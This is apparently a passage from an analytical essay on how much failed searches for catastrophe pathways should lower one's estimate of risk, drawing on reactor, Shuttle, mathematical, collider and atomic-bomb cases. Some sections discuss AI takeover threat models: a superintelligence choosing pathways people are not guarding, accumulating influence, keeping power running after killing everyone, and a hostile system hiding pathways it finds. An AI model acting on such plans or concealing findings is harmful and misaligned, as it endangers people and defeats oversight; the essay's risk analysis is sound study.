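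Another 52 doctors in Tel Aviv each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes for a man who had just had a heart attack: death in hospital, death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of these had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

One objection is that the doctors took the question as a hint, assuming that nobody would ask about a very unlikely outcome. Redelmeier and colleagues reply that such a hint should raise the estimate for whatever the question mentions, even when there are only two possibilities. When they asked Toronto medical students about the same patient, one group put his chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% and the other put his chance of dying at 21%, for a total of 99%. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found some pairs of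 opposite estimates that added up to more than 100% and others that added up to less, which support theory does not allow. Their results weaken the theory more than they weaken the finding about long lists.

The miss rate is itself a catch-all. A searcher who asks "what is the chance that I overlooked something?" will tend to give too low a number, for the same reason that the doctors gave too little to "none of the above". Naming some ways to overlook a pathway should help. Slovic and colleagues list six that have caught experts, and among them are these:

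- Several safeguards fail together. A single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems, because nobody had kept their electrical cables apart.
- The parts of a system affect each other. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls.
- People respond to a safety measure. Levees make floods rarer, so more people build on the flood plain, and the average yearly damage can rise.
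- Harm builds up slowly. Coal miners' accidents were obvious long before anyone noticed what acid rain did to lakes and forests.

Unpacking can also make estimates less accurate. In Tel Aviv, every group's estimate was higher than the rate in published studies, so drawing attention to a possibility moved the doctors' estimates further from that rate. No experiment has found a level of detail that gives the right answer. A person's estimate of the miss rate may therefore depend on how many ways to overlook a pathway they list, from 5% for a sceptic who lists none to 99% for a worried person who lists thirty.

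### Fields where the answer came out

#### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which used fault trees to estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. In its summary, the commission concluded that the risks to the public were comparatively small. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open, and part of its core melted.

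The study had covered the broad course of the Three Mile Island accident. It gave more weight than regulators then did to small leaks that follow a routine fault, and the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits it with identifying the main weaknesses behind the accident. It anticipated the operators' actions much less well. They misread the state of the reactor and turned down emergency pumps that were working properly. The study had allowed for people who forget a step or leave a valve in the wrong position, but hardly at all for people who misunderstand the situation and so take the wrong action. Slovic and colleagues use the accident as their example of experts overlooking human error.

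The study found this pathway if the standard the searcher set beforehand required only a possible method for each broad step, but missed it if the standard required the actual sequence, including the operators' mistake.

*Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* compared the accident with the study's estimates. American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, and the study's probability for a release of that kind was consistent with one occurring in that time. But one accident is a weak test. The chance of at least one in 400 reactor-years would be 10% if such accidents happened once every 4,000 reactor-years, and 98% if they happened once every 100. The accident therefore doesn't strongly contradict either rate, although one is 40 times the other. A committee that reviewed the study in 1978 thought its figures were much less certain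 than stated, and wrote that "we are certain that the error bands are understated".

#### The Space Shuttle

NASA has compared what people believed about the Space Shuttle's risk with what they later learned. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in 1986, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used what they had learned since to recalculate the risk of past flights. They got roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights, falling to about 1 in 90 for the last ones. Two of the 135 missions ended with the loss of the shuttle.

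The engineers' figure left out about nine tenths of the early risk. Much of the missing risk came from dangers that people had seen but underrated, so this does not imply a detection rate of 10%. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights before one failed on Challenger. Foam had hit shuttles many times before a piece broke Columbia's wing in 2003. In both cases, someone had thought of the pathway but the organisation had not accepted it.

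In its safety guidance, NASA now tells designers of new spacecraft to allow for "unknown and underappreciated" risks by leaving a margin between the risk they calculate and the risk they are willing to accept. Designers who double the calculated risk are assuming that their analysis covered only half of the actual risk. The margin should shrink as a spacecraft makes more flights, since each flight is a chance to discover hidden faults.

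#### Pólya's conjecture

In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya considered sorting whole numbers by whether they have an odd or even number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 (2 × 2 × 3) goes in the odd group and 10 (2 × 5) goes in the even group. He conjectured that if you sort the whole numbers from 1 up to any limit of 2 or more, the even group is never larger than the odd group.

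The smallest exception to the conjecture is 906,150,257, so anyone who tested every limit up to 900 million would have found none. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that an exception existed but could not name one. Sherman Lehman found one in 1960, and Minoru Tanaka identified the smallest in 1980.

The 900 million cases tested were all small numbers, and the exceptions were all large ones, so the tests were far from independent searches. In the repeated-search formula, the undiscoverable share was 1 for anyone who stopped before reaching the exceptions. People searching for pathways to catastrophe also start with whatever is easiest to examine, usually present technology and familiar weapons.

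#### Old flaws in software

During 2025 and 2026, AI systems found serious security flaws in widely used programs. Some had existed for decades in code that many skilled people had reviewed and that others had strong reasons to attack. Each of those reviews was a search that failed to find these flaws, so the miss rate for them was 100%.

This is evidence that human reviewers share a blind spot. It doesn't give an overall miss rate, because calculating one would require knowing how many flaws the reviewers had already found and fixed, and how many neither people nor AI systems have found.

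### How far these cases resemble an unprecedented catastrophe

All four cases are remembered because someone missed something. Conjectures that held and reviews that caught every flaw are rarely written about, so an estimate of the miss rate based on these cases would be too high. The cases are better evidence of how searches fail than of how often they fail.

Of these cases, reactors are the least like an unprecedented catastrophe. The analysts had complete drawings, records of how often valves and pumps break, and a system that stayed the same while they studied it. They could also check their work against accidents. For some structures, such as dams, engineers can estimate the risk of failure without identifying a pathway. Slovic and colleagues wrote that about 1 in 300 dams fails when its reservoir first fills, and engineers can apply that rate to a new dam. Human extinction has no record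 of past cases from which to calculate a similar rate.

The early shuttle is a closer match because it was a new system that people had to judge before it had much of a history. Software resembles a deliberate catastrophe, because an attacker needs only one flaw and can look for it where reviewers didn't. But a programmer can run the code to see whether a suspected flaw is real, and a mathematician can check an exception to Pólya's conjecture by counting. Nobody can try out a route to extinction, so a searcher is more likely to reject a real one by mistake.

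Another difference is that every answer in the list experiments was something the participants already knew about, such as a dead battery or a degree in history. Thinking of a new combination of events should be harder than remembering a familiar cause, which suggests a detection rate below the Oklahoma figures. But a serious panel might do better than the participants, because it may work for a year, while they spent a short time on problems they had little reason to care about.

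### Planting known faults

Programmers sometimes test how well a code review works by planting faults in the program beforehand. If the reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate for faults of that kind is about 60%. If they also find 15 real faults, the program probably had about 25 real faults, of which about 10 remain. Airports similarly test luggage screeners by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of bags.

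To test how often a search misses working pathways, an organiser could write a detailed description of an imaginary city, with its ports, hospitals, laboratories and power supply, and build in several routes to disaster that specialists agree would work. The searchers get the description and as much time as they would give to the real question. Some descriptions should contain no working route, so that the organiser can also measure how often the searchers accept a false one.

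The result will be imprecise unless many faults are planted. Finding 12 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 39% to 78%. A more serious problem is that the organiser has to think of the faults, and will probably plant ones that people with a similar education would also look for. Real pathways are likely to be harder to find than planted ones, so the measured detection rate is best treated as an upper limit. Taking the faults from obscure real accidents helps a little.

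### Past disasters with the ending hidden

A second test uses disasters that have already happened. The organiser collects what a careful person could have known ten years before each one, removes names and dates, and asks people who don't recognise the case to list the ways things might go wrong. These searchers have to think of the accounts themselves, whereas the judge in the earlier test of standards accepted or rejected an account that somebody else had written.

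Browns Ferry would make a good case. The organiser could give engineers a file containing a plan of the plant with the cable routes marked, and ask how the plant might lose all its emergency cooling. The file should also include the hundreds of other details that the plant's designers had to think about, because showing little except the cables would give the answer away. Someone who doesn't know what happened should therefore choose the file's contents.

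Famous disasters such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 are useless for estimating how often searchers miss real pathways, because the searchers already know what happened. AI systems are poor substitutes for searchers who don't know the case, because their training data usually includes it. Even with suitable cases, a small set gives only a rough estimate. If searchers find the true cause in 3 cases out of 10, their real detection rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

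The test has a clear advantage over planting faults because no one had to imagine the disasters. But every disaster in the record left people alive to study it, and most were far smaller than the catastrophe in question. If larger catastrophes need longer or stranger chains of events, a searcher's success at finding pathways to dam failures and fires will overstate their ability to find pathways to extinction.

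### Comparing two teams

The third method needs no known answers. Two teams search separately for pathways of the same kind, and the organiser counts how many appear on both lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting the marked ones in a second.

Suppose the first team finds 12 pathways and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team's finds serve as a sample of all the pathways there are. The first team had found 6 of those 10, so it has probably found about 60% of the total. If 12 is 60% of the total, the total is 20. In general:

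estimated total = (first team's finds × second team's finds) ÷ finds in common

Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different pathways, which leaves about 4 that neither has found. The first team has about a 60% chance of finding a given pathway, the second has a 50% chance (6 out of 12), and together they have an 80% chance.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. It would be 30 with 4 pathways in common and 15 with 8. The overlap depends in turn on deciding when two differently worded pathways are the same, and someone who matches them generously can easily count 8 where a stricter judge counts 4.

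The method assumes that a pathway on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice some pathways are easier to think of, so both teams are likely to find them. Suppose there are 30 pathways, 10 easy and 20 hard, and each team finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each team then finds 10 on average, with between 6 and 7 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 15, half the true number. The estimate also leaves out any pathways that neither team could ever find. The 4 unfound pathways in the first example are therefore a minimum for any two teams with similar training, and so is the 21.5 in the experiment with mechanics, if its participants shared blind spots.

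Dividing the work between teams causes the opposite error. If one team takes biology and the other takes computer networks, they will find few of the same pathways, and the formula will overestimate the total. Both teams should get the whole question, and neither should see the other's list.

The method also can't be used directly on a failed search. If two teams both find nothing, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. There may be no pathways, or both teams may have missed them all. The teams first need to estimate their find rate on a related question where they do find pathways, such as how a disaster could kill a million people, and then lower it because the original question is harder. If the first team's 60% rate applied unchanged to routes to extinction, its failure to find one would lower a credence of 10% to 4.5%, assuming an unused-pathway rate of 0.1. If the team were half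 as likely to find routes to extinction, the credence would fall to 7.4%.

### Settling on a value

A sensible estimate starts from the measured rate at which the most similar search available found real pathways, and adjusts it. For one person who thinks about the question for an evening, the Oklahoma figure of about a third is probably the highest defensible rate, since the answers there were familiar. A rate as low as 5% is also believable. With a prior of 10% and, again, an unused-pathway rate of 0.1, rates from a third down to 5% give a credence between 7.1% and 9.6%. The rate should be higher for a panel of varied specialists who work separately before they pool their lists, perhaps between 20% and 60%, which lowers the credence to between 8.3% and 4.5%. These ranges are judgements, and a test on planted faults or old disasters could raise or lower them.

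These ranges should also be wider than feels natural. Slovic and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, but 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would collapse, each giving a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing it. None of the seven ranges contained the actual height.

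For a single failed search, a searcher who is unsure of the detection rate can use its average, even if the range is wide. If 10% and 50% seem equally likely, using 30% gives exactly the right answer, because both failure probabilities change in proportion to the detection rate. Using the average no longer works when searches accumulate, because each failure makes the lower rate more likely.

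## When the pathway would be chosen by a more capable agent

An AI system that was trying to defeat humanity could choose among all the pathways it was able to find, including any that people had missed, and it would have good reason to avoid the ones they were guarding against. Cars don't break down in whatever way mechanics are least likely to list. Detection rates from experiments on cars and college majors may therefore be much too high for a search for the pathway such a system would choose.

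In the repeated-search formula, the worry is that the undiscoverable share is close to 1, which keeps the likelihood ratio close to 1. If the share is 0.95 and the unused-pathway rate is 0.1, even an unlimited number of failed searches would only lower a credence of 10% to 9.6%.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky set out the reasoning in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), using the chess champion Garry Kasparov as an example. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell a world champion from an ordinary grandmaster by their moves, so his best guess at the next move would be the same for both. But he would still expect Kasparov to beat the grandmaster. Likewise, a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn, yet confidently expects to arrive.

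Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess program Stockfish to make the same point in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that when a beginner makes a move that looks pointless, it probably is, but when Stockfish makes one, the onlooker has probably missed something about the position and should expect Stockfish to do better than the board suggests.

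Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in his 2025 *Book Review* that he thinks nobody has to outline how a superintelligent AI would win, "any more than you need to know which chess moves will beat you". He adds that people probably wouldn't understand why they had lost even afterwards.

### Where the confidence comes from

Chess players have very good evidence about who will win. The Elo system rates players on their past results and converts the difference between two ratings, D, into the weaker player's expected score:

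expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

The blogger titotal, an amateur chess player, used ratings in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* to estimate their own chances as 1 in 500 against a master rated 2200 and 1 in 24,000 against Magnus Carlsen, rated 2853. These are expected scores, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half, and they imply a rating of about 1100 for titotal. Against Stockfish 14, with an estimated rating of 3549, the formula gives about 1 in 1.3 million, although titotal warns that it is crude for such large gaps.

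Suppose titotal spends an hour trying to work out how Carlsen would win, and fails. This failure adds nothing to the forecast that Carlsen would win, because titotal would probably also have failed if the opponent had been another amateur, whose moves are also hard to predict. Confidence in Carlsen comes entirely from his record, as one reader of *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out about Kasparov.

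Yudkowsky and Soares also have examples that don't involve an opponent. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their passage on a lottery ticket that will almost certainly lose and an ice cube that will melt in hot water, although nobody can predict the winning numbers or the path of each molecule. They call such forecasts easy calls. Each one has its own support:

| Forecast | What nobody can predict | What supports the forecast |
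|---|---|---|
| Carlsen will beat an amateur | His moves | Results of earlier games |
| The friend will reach the airport | The turns | The friend's wish to get there, driving ability and knowledge of the city |
| The ice cube will melt | The path of each molecule | Physics, which shows that almost all the paths end in melting |
| The ticket will lose | The winning numbers | The number of possible combinations |
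| A hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity | Its methods | Disputed |

There is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, and nobody can count the possible outcomes as one can for a lottery. Yudkowsky and Soares base their forecast on the arguments that training gives an AI goals its makers didn't intend, and that a mind far better than ours at planning and invention would achieve its goals. Those arguments may justify a high credence, but readers have to judge them separately, because people's inability to foresee the AI's methods adds no support to the forecast.

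The chess argument therefore implies that a failed search should lower a credence only slightly, but it gives no reason to start with a high one. With the same undiscoverable share of 0.95, unlimited failures would lower a credence of 1% to 0.96% and one of 90% to 89.6%.

People on both sides sometimes infer too much from our inability to predict a more capable agent. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* doubles the odds of doom only once, on the grounds that powerful systems can do unpredictable things. Its author says this would raise a forecast of 13% to 30%, though doubling the odds gives 23%. But if unpredictability only makes a failed search for a pathway uninformative, it shouldn't raise the forecast at all. One reader replied that the arguments for survival are just as incomplete, and started from about 50% "for sheer lack of evidence either way". But ignorance doesn't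 single out 50%. Someone equally ignorant about extinction, permanent loss of control and survival with control could give each a probability of one third, which makes the chance of disaster two thirds.

### If the agent might not be so capable

Few people are certain that an AI catastrophe would involve an agent far beyond human ability. Someone who is unsure should divide their credence between catastrophes with and without such an agent, and apply a different miss rate to each.

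Suppose someone's credence in a catastrophe is 10%, split evenly between one caused by a vastly superior AI and one caused by people or by AI of roughly human ability. A long series of searches would miss 95% of the real pathways to the first kind and 40% of those to the second. For simplicity, suppose also that a pathway exists only if the catastrophe happens. If all the searches fail, credence in a catastrophe caused by a vastly superior AI falls from 5% to 4.9%, while credence in the other kind falls from 5% to 2.1%. Total credence falls to 7%.

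The superhuman kind's share of the remaining danger has risen from half to 70%, but this doesn't mean that the danger has grown. Earl Warren made that mistake when he reasoned about patient saboteurs.

### Limits on what skill can achieve

*Why I don't believe in doom* argues that failed searches do count against a quick catastrophe, because people's inability to produce real plans suggests that such plans are hard to make. A reader replied that the plan an AI would make is what matters, not the plans people can make. To keep the undiscoverable share well below 1, the sceptic needs a reason to think that the AI's options are limited in ways people can recognise.

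#### Physics and chaos

One possible reason is that people already know the relevant science. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes this case for energy. Because the physics of producing energy is so well understood, the author suspects that anything a superintelligence built would be something people had already considered, even if they had never made it work. That is plausible for power stations, but less so for attacks on software or ways of manipulating people, where nobody has a comparable list of what is possible.

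Chaos may also limit an AI by preventing it from predicting the results of its actions. Heninger (2023) uses a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces between round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Suppose that each collision multiplies any error in the ball's position by ten (an invented figure). An error the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, then grows to a centimetre after eight collisions. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely allows only three more collisions before the prediction fails. A commenter on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* concluded from the chess experiment that in an uncertain world greater intelligence helps on average over a long time, but may not decide a single struggle for world domination.

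However, an agent that can keep correcting its course doesn't need to predict very far ahead. Another reader of *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20°C without forecasting the weather. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a plan that has to work the first time, such as a surprise attack everywhere at once, but much less of one to an AI that spends years gathering money and influence and changes its methods whenever one fails.

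#### Slow experiments

An AI that thinks very quickly may still have to wait for experimental results. One reader of *Why I don’t believe in doom* proposed a plan in which an AI reaches the internet and designs a deadly new virus within a day. Another replied that nobody can design one without repeated real-world tests or simulations that need far more computing power than is available. Tests take time and require laboratories, whose staff might notice what they were making.

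A third reader agreed that the AI would need experiments, but expected it to run a research programme far more efficiently than people could. If that is right, slow experiments would delay a catastrophe without preventing it. The delay could still matter a great deal. The post's author argues only against doom within days, weeks or months of the first AI with human-level general abilities, and thinks a couple of years would give people time to build other systems and use them for safety work. But a sceptic can't dismiss a catastrophe by 2070 on the grounds that experiments are slow.

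#### Handicaps

In the board game Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones. The same sceptic thinks that even a player with infinite computing power would lose to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, if AlphaZero started with 20 extra stones. Conquering the world from inside a computer might be similarly hopeless.

A handicap that decides the game between one pair of players may not decide it between another. According to *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?*, Carlsen could beat a top engine that played without its queen, but the author would almost certainly lose to Carlsen even if Carlsen played without his. To predict whether a more capable agent would defeat humanity, one would have to know both how large the gap in ability is and how much the starting position favours humanity.

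People start out controlling the armies, factories and power stations, and an AI needs someone to keep its electricity on. Mowshowitz doubts that people would keep this advantage, because he expects them to hand control of almost everything to AI systems voluntarily, with few safeguards. His disagreement with the sceptic is then largely about what people will do before any contest begins, and people looking for a pathway can investigate that without imagining what a superintelligence would think of.

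### Reasons that nobody would expect to see

If failed searches are uninformative when the agent is clever enough, other people can use the same defence. Someone who believes that a secret group controls every government can say that its methods are too subtle for outsiders to discover.

Philosophers of religion have argued about this kind of reasoning for decades. In 1979 William Rowe described a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for several days before it dies. Neither he nor anyone else could think of a good that would justify God in allowing this, so he concluded that there probably isn't one. In 1984 Stephen Wykstra replied that failing to see a reason supports the conclusion that there is none only if we would expect to see a reason if there were one. He thought people were about as likely to discern God's purposes as a one-month-old is to discern why its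 parents let it suffer some pain.

Wykstra's condition requires a reasonable detection rate. If people had a 5% chance of seeing the reason for the fawn's suffering, and no such reason could exist without God, then failing to see one would have a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which is far too weak to support Rowe's conclusion.

#### The sceptical objection

Critics reply that Wykstra's defence makes too much unknowable. The philosopher Bruce Russell argued that if God can have reasons beyond our understanding for allowing suffering, he can also have them for deceiving us. God might have created the world a hundred years ago, complete with fossils and false memories. We wouldn't expect to understand why, so our failure to think of a reason would be no evidence against it. In 2003 Michael Almeida and Graham Oppy argued that a person who thinks any suffering may serve a hidden good has no clear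 reason to rescue the fawn.

An extreme version of the chess argument has a similar problem. If an AI can always have a method that nobody could discover, then no safeguard should reassure anyone, and a superintelligence might already be running the world unnoticed. But a friendly AI might equally have an undiscoverable way to protect people from a hostile one, or the hostile AI might have an undiscoverable reason to leave them alone. It is selective to appeal to unknown methods only when they lead to disaster.

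The best answer is to apply Wykstra's condition separately to each claim. People might notice that somebody has built a superintelligence even if they can't discover its plan, because building it would take a lot of electricity, many computer chips and a large staff. Likewise, even if a secret world government's methods were undetectable, one would expect a defector or a leaked document after enough years. By contrast, some companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence. This doesn't show that they will succeed or that the result would be hostile, but it gives people something to investigate other than the superintelligence's plan.

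In discussing Wykstra's baby, Rowe noted that loving parents who let a child suffer for reasons it can't understand usually stay and comfort it, so the child can see that they care even when their reasons are hidden. A hidden plan may likewise have visible parts, since an AI that needed money, materials or human helpers would have to get them somewhere.

### Making a human search informative

#### Looking for bottlenecks

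Searchers can look for things that any agent would need, however clever, instead of trying to guess its plan. An AI that killed everyone would need a way to keep itself running afterwards, if it cared about surviving. In the discussion of the virus plan, one reader objected that the computers would stop when the power failed. The plan's proposer answered that robots could collect generators, solar panels and home batteries, and eventually repair the grid. Engineers could check how long such supplies would last and what the robots would need for repairs. Similarly, a chess novice who can't foresee a master's moves still knows that a player with only a king left can never deliver checkmate.

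Failing to find a way around a bottleneck is informative only if the searchers understand the bottleneck well and every pathway has to pass through it. The need for generators, for example, wouldn't be a bottleneck for an AI that didn't care about its own survival.

#### Restricting the search to weaker systems

People can better judge what an AI that has roughly human ability or uses only familiar methods could do. Failing to find a pathway to catastrophe for such an AI is therefore stronger evidence, but only about catastrophes that such an AI could cause.

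Mowshowitz thinks a superintelligence would win even if every exotic technology were ruled out. If he is right, some pathways use only methods people know about, and competent searchers should have a fair chance of finding one, so he can't dismiss their failure to find one as meaningless. He could consistently reply that they have already succeeded, since he thinks the broad steps, such as making money and hiring people, are obvious. Critics can then examine whether those steps would work.

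A generally more capable agent also isn't necessarily better at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which Stockfish recommended a line of play as winning, and recognised it as a draw only when the author went through it move by move. The author concludes that an AI could be dangerous without being better than people at every task. But uneven ability means that the undiscoverable share may be much lower in some fields than in others, so searchers should estimate it separately for each.

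#### Searching with AI

The novice in the chess argument has no help, but chess websites now let any player compare their moves with Stockfish's, as titotal describes. An amateur can therefore find out how Carlsen would beat them. People searching for pathways can likewise use the strongest AI they have, even though it is weaker than the one they fear.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI reduced the undiscoverable share from 0.95 to 0.7, and that the search had a 90% chance of finding any pathway that remained discoverable. With an unused-pathway rate of 0.1, a failed search would lower a credence of 10% to 7.7%, compared with 9.6% without the AI. An organiser could measure the actual improvement by giving the same imaginary city, with planted routes to disaster, to one team with AI and one without, and repeating the test with each new generation of AI. If every generation found working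 routes that specialists had missed, the undiscoverable share was high and may still be. If several generations found nothing new, the share is probably lower than people feared, although a sudden jump in ability could change that.

AI systems that learn mainly from human writing may share human blind spots. AlphaZero avoided this problem by learning chess without any human games, and beat Stockfish after less than 24 hours of training, according to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*. AlphaZero could practise because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, but nobody has a reliable simulation of the world in which an AI could practise causing catastrophes.

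A system may also report no pathway for reasons unrelated to whether one exists. Developers train many systems to refuse questions about weapons, so the organiser has to record a refusal separately from a failed search. A system with hostile goals might find a pathway and hide it, so its failure to report one would be poor evidence that none exists.

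## Showing that a pathway is impossible

In the 18th century, people in Königsberg tried to find a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. They all failed, but a route they hadn't tried might still have worked. In 1736 Leonhard Euler proved that no such walk existed. Every time walkers pass through a part of the city, they use two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. A part with an odd number of bridges must therefore be where the walk starts or ends. All four parts of Königsberg had an odd number, but a walk can start or end in at most two of them.

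Euler's argument covers every route, including those nobody had thought of, whereas years of failed walks might have shown only that the walkers lacked imagination. A similar argument about a catastrophe avoids the limit that shared blind spots put on failed searches. With an undiscoverable share of 0.4 and an unused-pathway rate of 0.1, no number of failures could bring a credence of 10% below 4.5%. But if someone reads an argument that would, if sound, rule the catastrophe out, their credence can fall much further. If they think the argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and would go back to 10% if it were, their credence should fall to 0.1%. It can fall lower still if they become surer of the argument.

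### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb tests, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy from that fusion might heat the surrounding air enough to keep the reaction going until the whole atmosphere had burned. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculations in 1946 in report LA-602.

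Such a fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses, so the three physicists didn't need to list all the ways a bomb might start one. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away, and air is so transparent that the radiation escapes. The physicists calculated the gain and the loss over a range of temperatures. Where they didn't know a quantity, they chose a value that made the fire more likely to spread. For example, in one version of the calculation they assumed that every collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause a reaction, whatever its energy.

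The losses were still larger than the gains. They wrote that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", in a summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin shrank at very high temperatures, which they found disquieting, but only bombs far larger than any then being considered could heat the air that much. With such bombs, the electrons would also lose energy to the light passing through the hot air, which would stop the reaction.

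LA-602 left open a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, as Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. The report also calls for further work, because its argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Kent also investigated a number that people later attached to this calculation. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. But LA-602 contains no probability and no basis for calculating one. Hans Bethe, another leading physicist at Los Alamos, thought that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. An argument from a constraint rules something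 out only if the physics and the arithmetic are right, so estimating a probability also requires judging how likely they are to be wrong.

### The collider at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, public worry grew after the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned in a magazine that the machine might produce strangelets, though he added that a disaster was "not plausible". Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain many strange quarks, particles that ordinary matter lacks. Wilczek then helped write the laboratory's safety review, and Jaffe, Busza and colleagues later revised it in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*.

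A short calculation was enough to dismiss one fear, that the collider would make a black hole. Even if all the energy of a collision were packed into the smallest volume it could plausibly occupy, gravity would be too weak by a factor of about 10²². An error by a factor of ten would make no difference here, though it might have mattered at the highest temperatures in the Los Alamos calculation, LA-602.

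Strangelets were harder to exclude. A negatively charged one might attract an ordinary nucleus, absorb it, and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. This would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough to do harm, the stable form to be negatively charged, and the collider to be able to make it. Jaffe and colleagues gave reasons to doubt all four conditions. For example, strangelets are cold compared with the fireball of a collision, so one is unlikely to form there. They thought these reasons were enough to exclude a disaster, but the theory of quarks was not precise enough to support all of them with exact calculations.

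#### Using natural collisions as evidence

Physicists therefore also looked at cosmic rays, fast particles that have been colliding with each other and with the Moon for billions of years. If collisions like those at RHIC could cause a disaster, some natural collision should already have caused one. This argument covers even mechanisms that nobody has imagined, as long as the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones in every way that matters.

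One fear was that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread outward at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at similar energies had happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us by now. Dividing the first number by the second gives an upper limit on the risk of 2 in 10³⁶. Counting only collisions between nuclei about as heavy as gold raises the limit to 2 in 10²⁶.

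Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's survival doesn't show that planet-destroying disasters are rare. People can exist only in places that have escaped destruction, so they would see a surviving Earth whether such disasters were rare or common. Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets to calculate a new limit on the rate of disasters that allows for this. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that their calculation contains a basic error. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time doesn't depend on when it formed, so we can't infer the rate from the Earth's formation date. The reply seems right about disasters that strike only existing planets. But even if their calculation fails, the Earth's survival alone still doesn't show that such disasters are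 rare.

The Moon raises a different problem, identified by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus there, so any strangelet produced would probably fly off at great speed and break apart in the lunar soil. At RHIC, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out slowly enough to survive.

Dar and colleagues looked instead at cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift until they became part of new stars, then destroy those stars in explosions resembling supernovae. People would still be around to see distant stars explode, so this evidence largely avoids Tegmark and Bostrom's objection. A typical galaxy has only a few supernovae per thousand years. From this rate, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet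 was below 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision, or below 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten years.

The table compares this limit with those that Jaffe and colleagues derived from the Moon. Each Moon limit depends on which natural collisions count as similar to those at RHIC. "Lower energy" means the energy of an older accelerator at Brookhaven. The last column is each limit multiplied by a world population of 6 billion.

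| Evidence | Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron at lower energy | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars: very heavy nuclei colliding head-on | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon: very heavy nuclei hitting iron at lower energy | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon: very heavy nuclei hitting iron at RHIC's energy | No limit | – |

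The comparison with the collider is inexact in ways that matter to the argument. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, argued that observations alone cannot establish a limit, and looked for ways each proposed limit might fail. For example, a strangelet that lasted a few seconds would decay in space long before it reached a star, but would have time to start growing in a laboratory. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that no fully satisfactory limit rests on observations alone, but added that having the properties needed to escape these limits would not make a strangelet more likely to form at RHIC.

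### A limit is not an estimate

In a later paper, Kent criticised how physicists had used these numbers. A limit of 2 in 100 million means that a much higher risk would probably have left traces that nobody has found, not that the risk is 2 in 100 million. The true risk could be zero, and is zero if current theory is correct.

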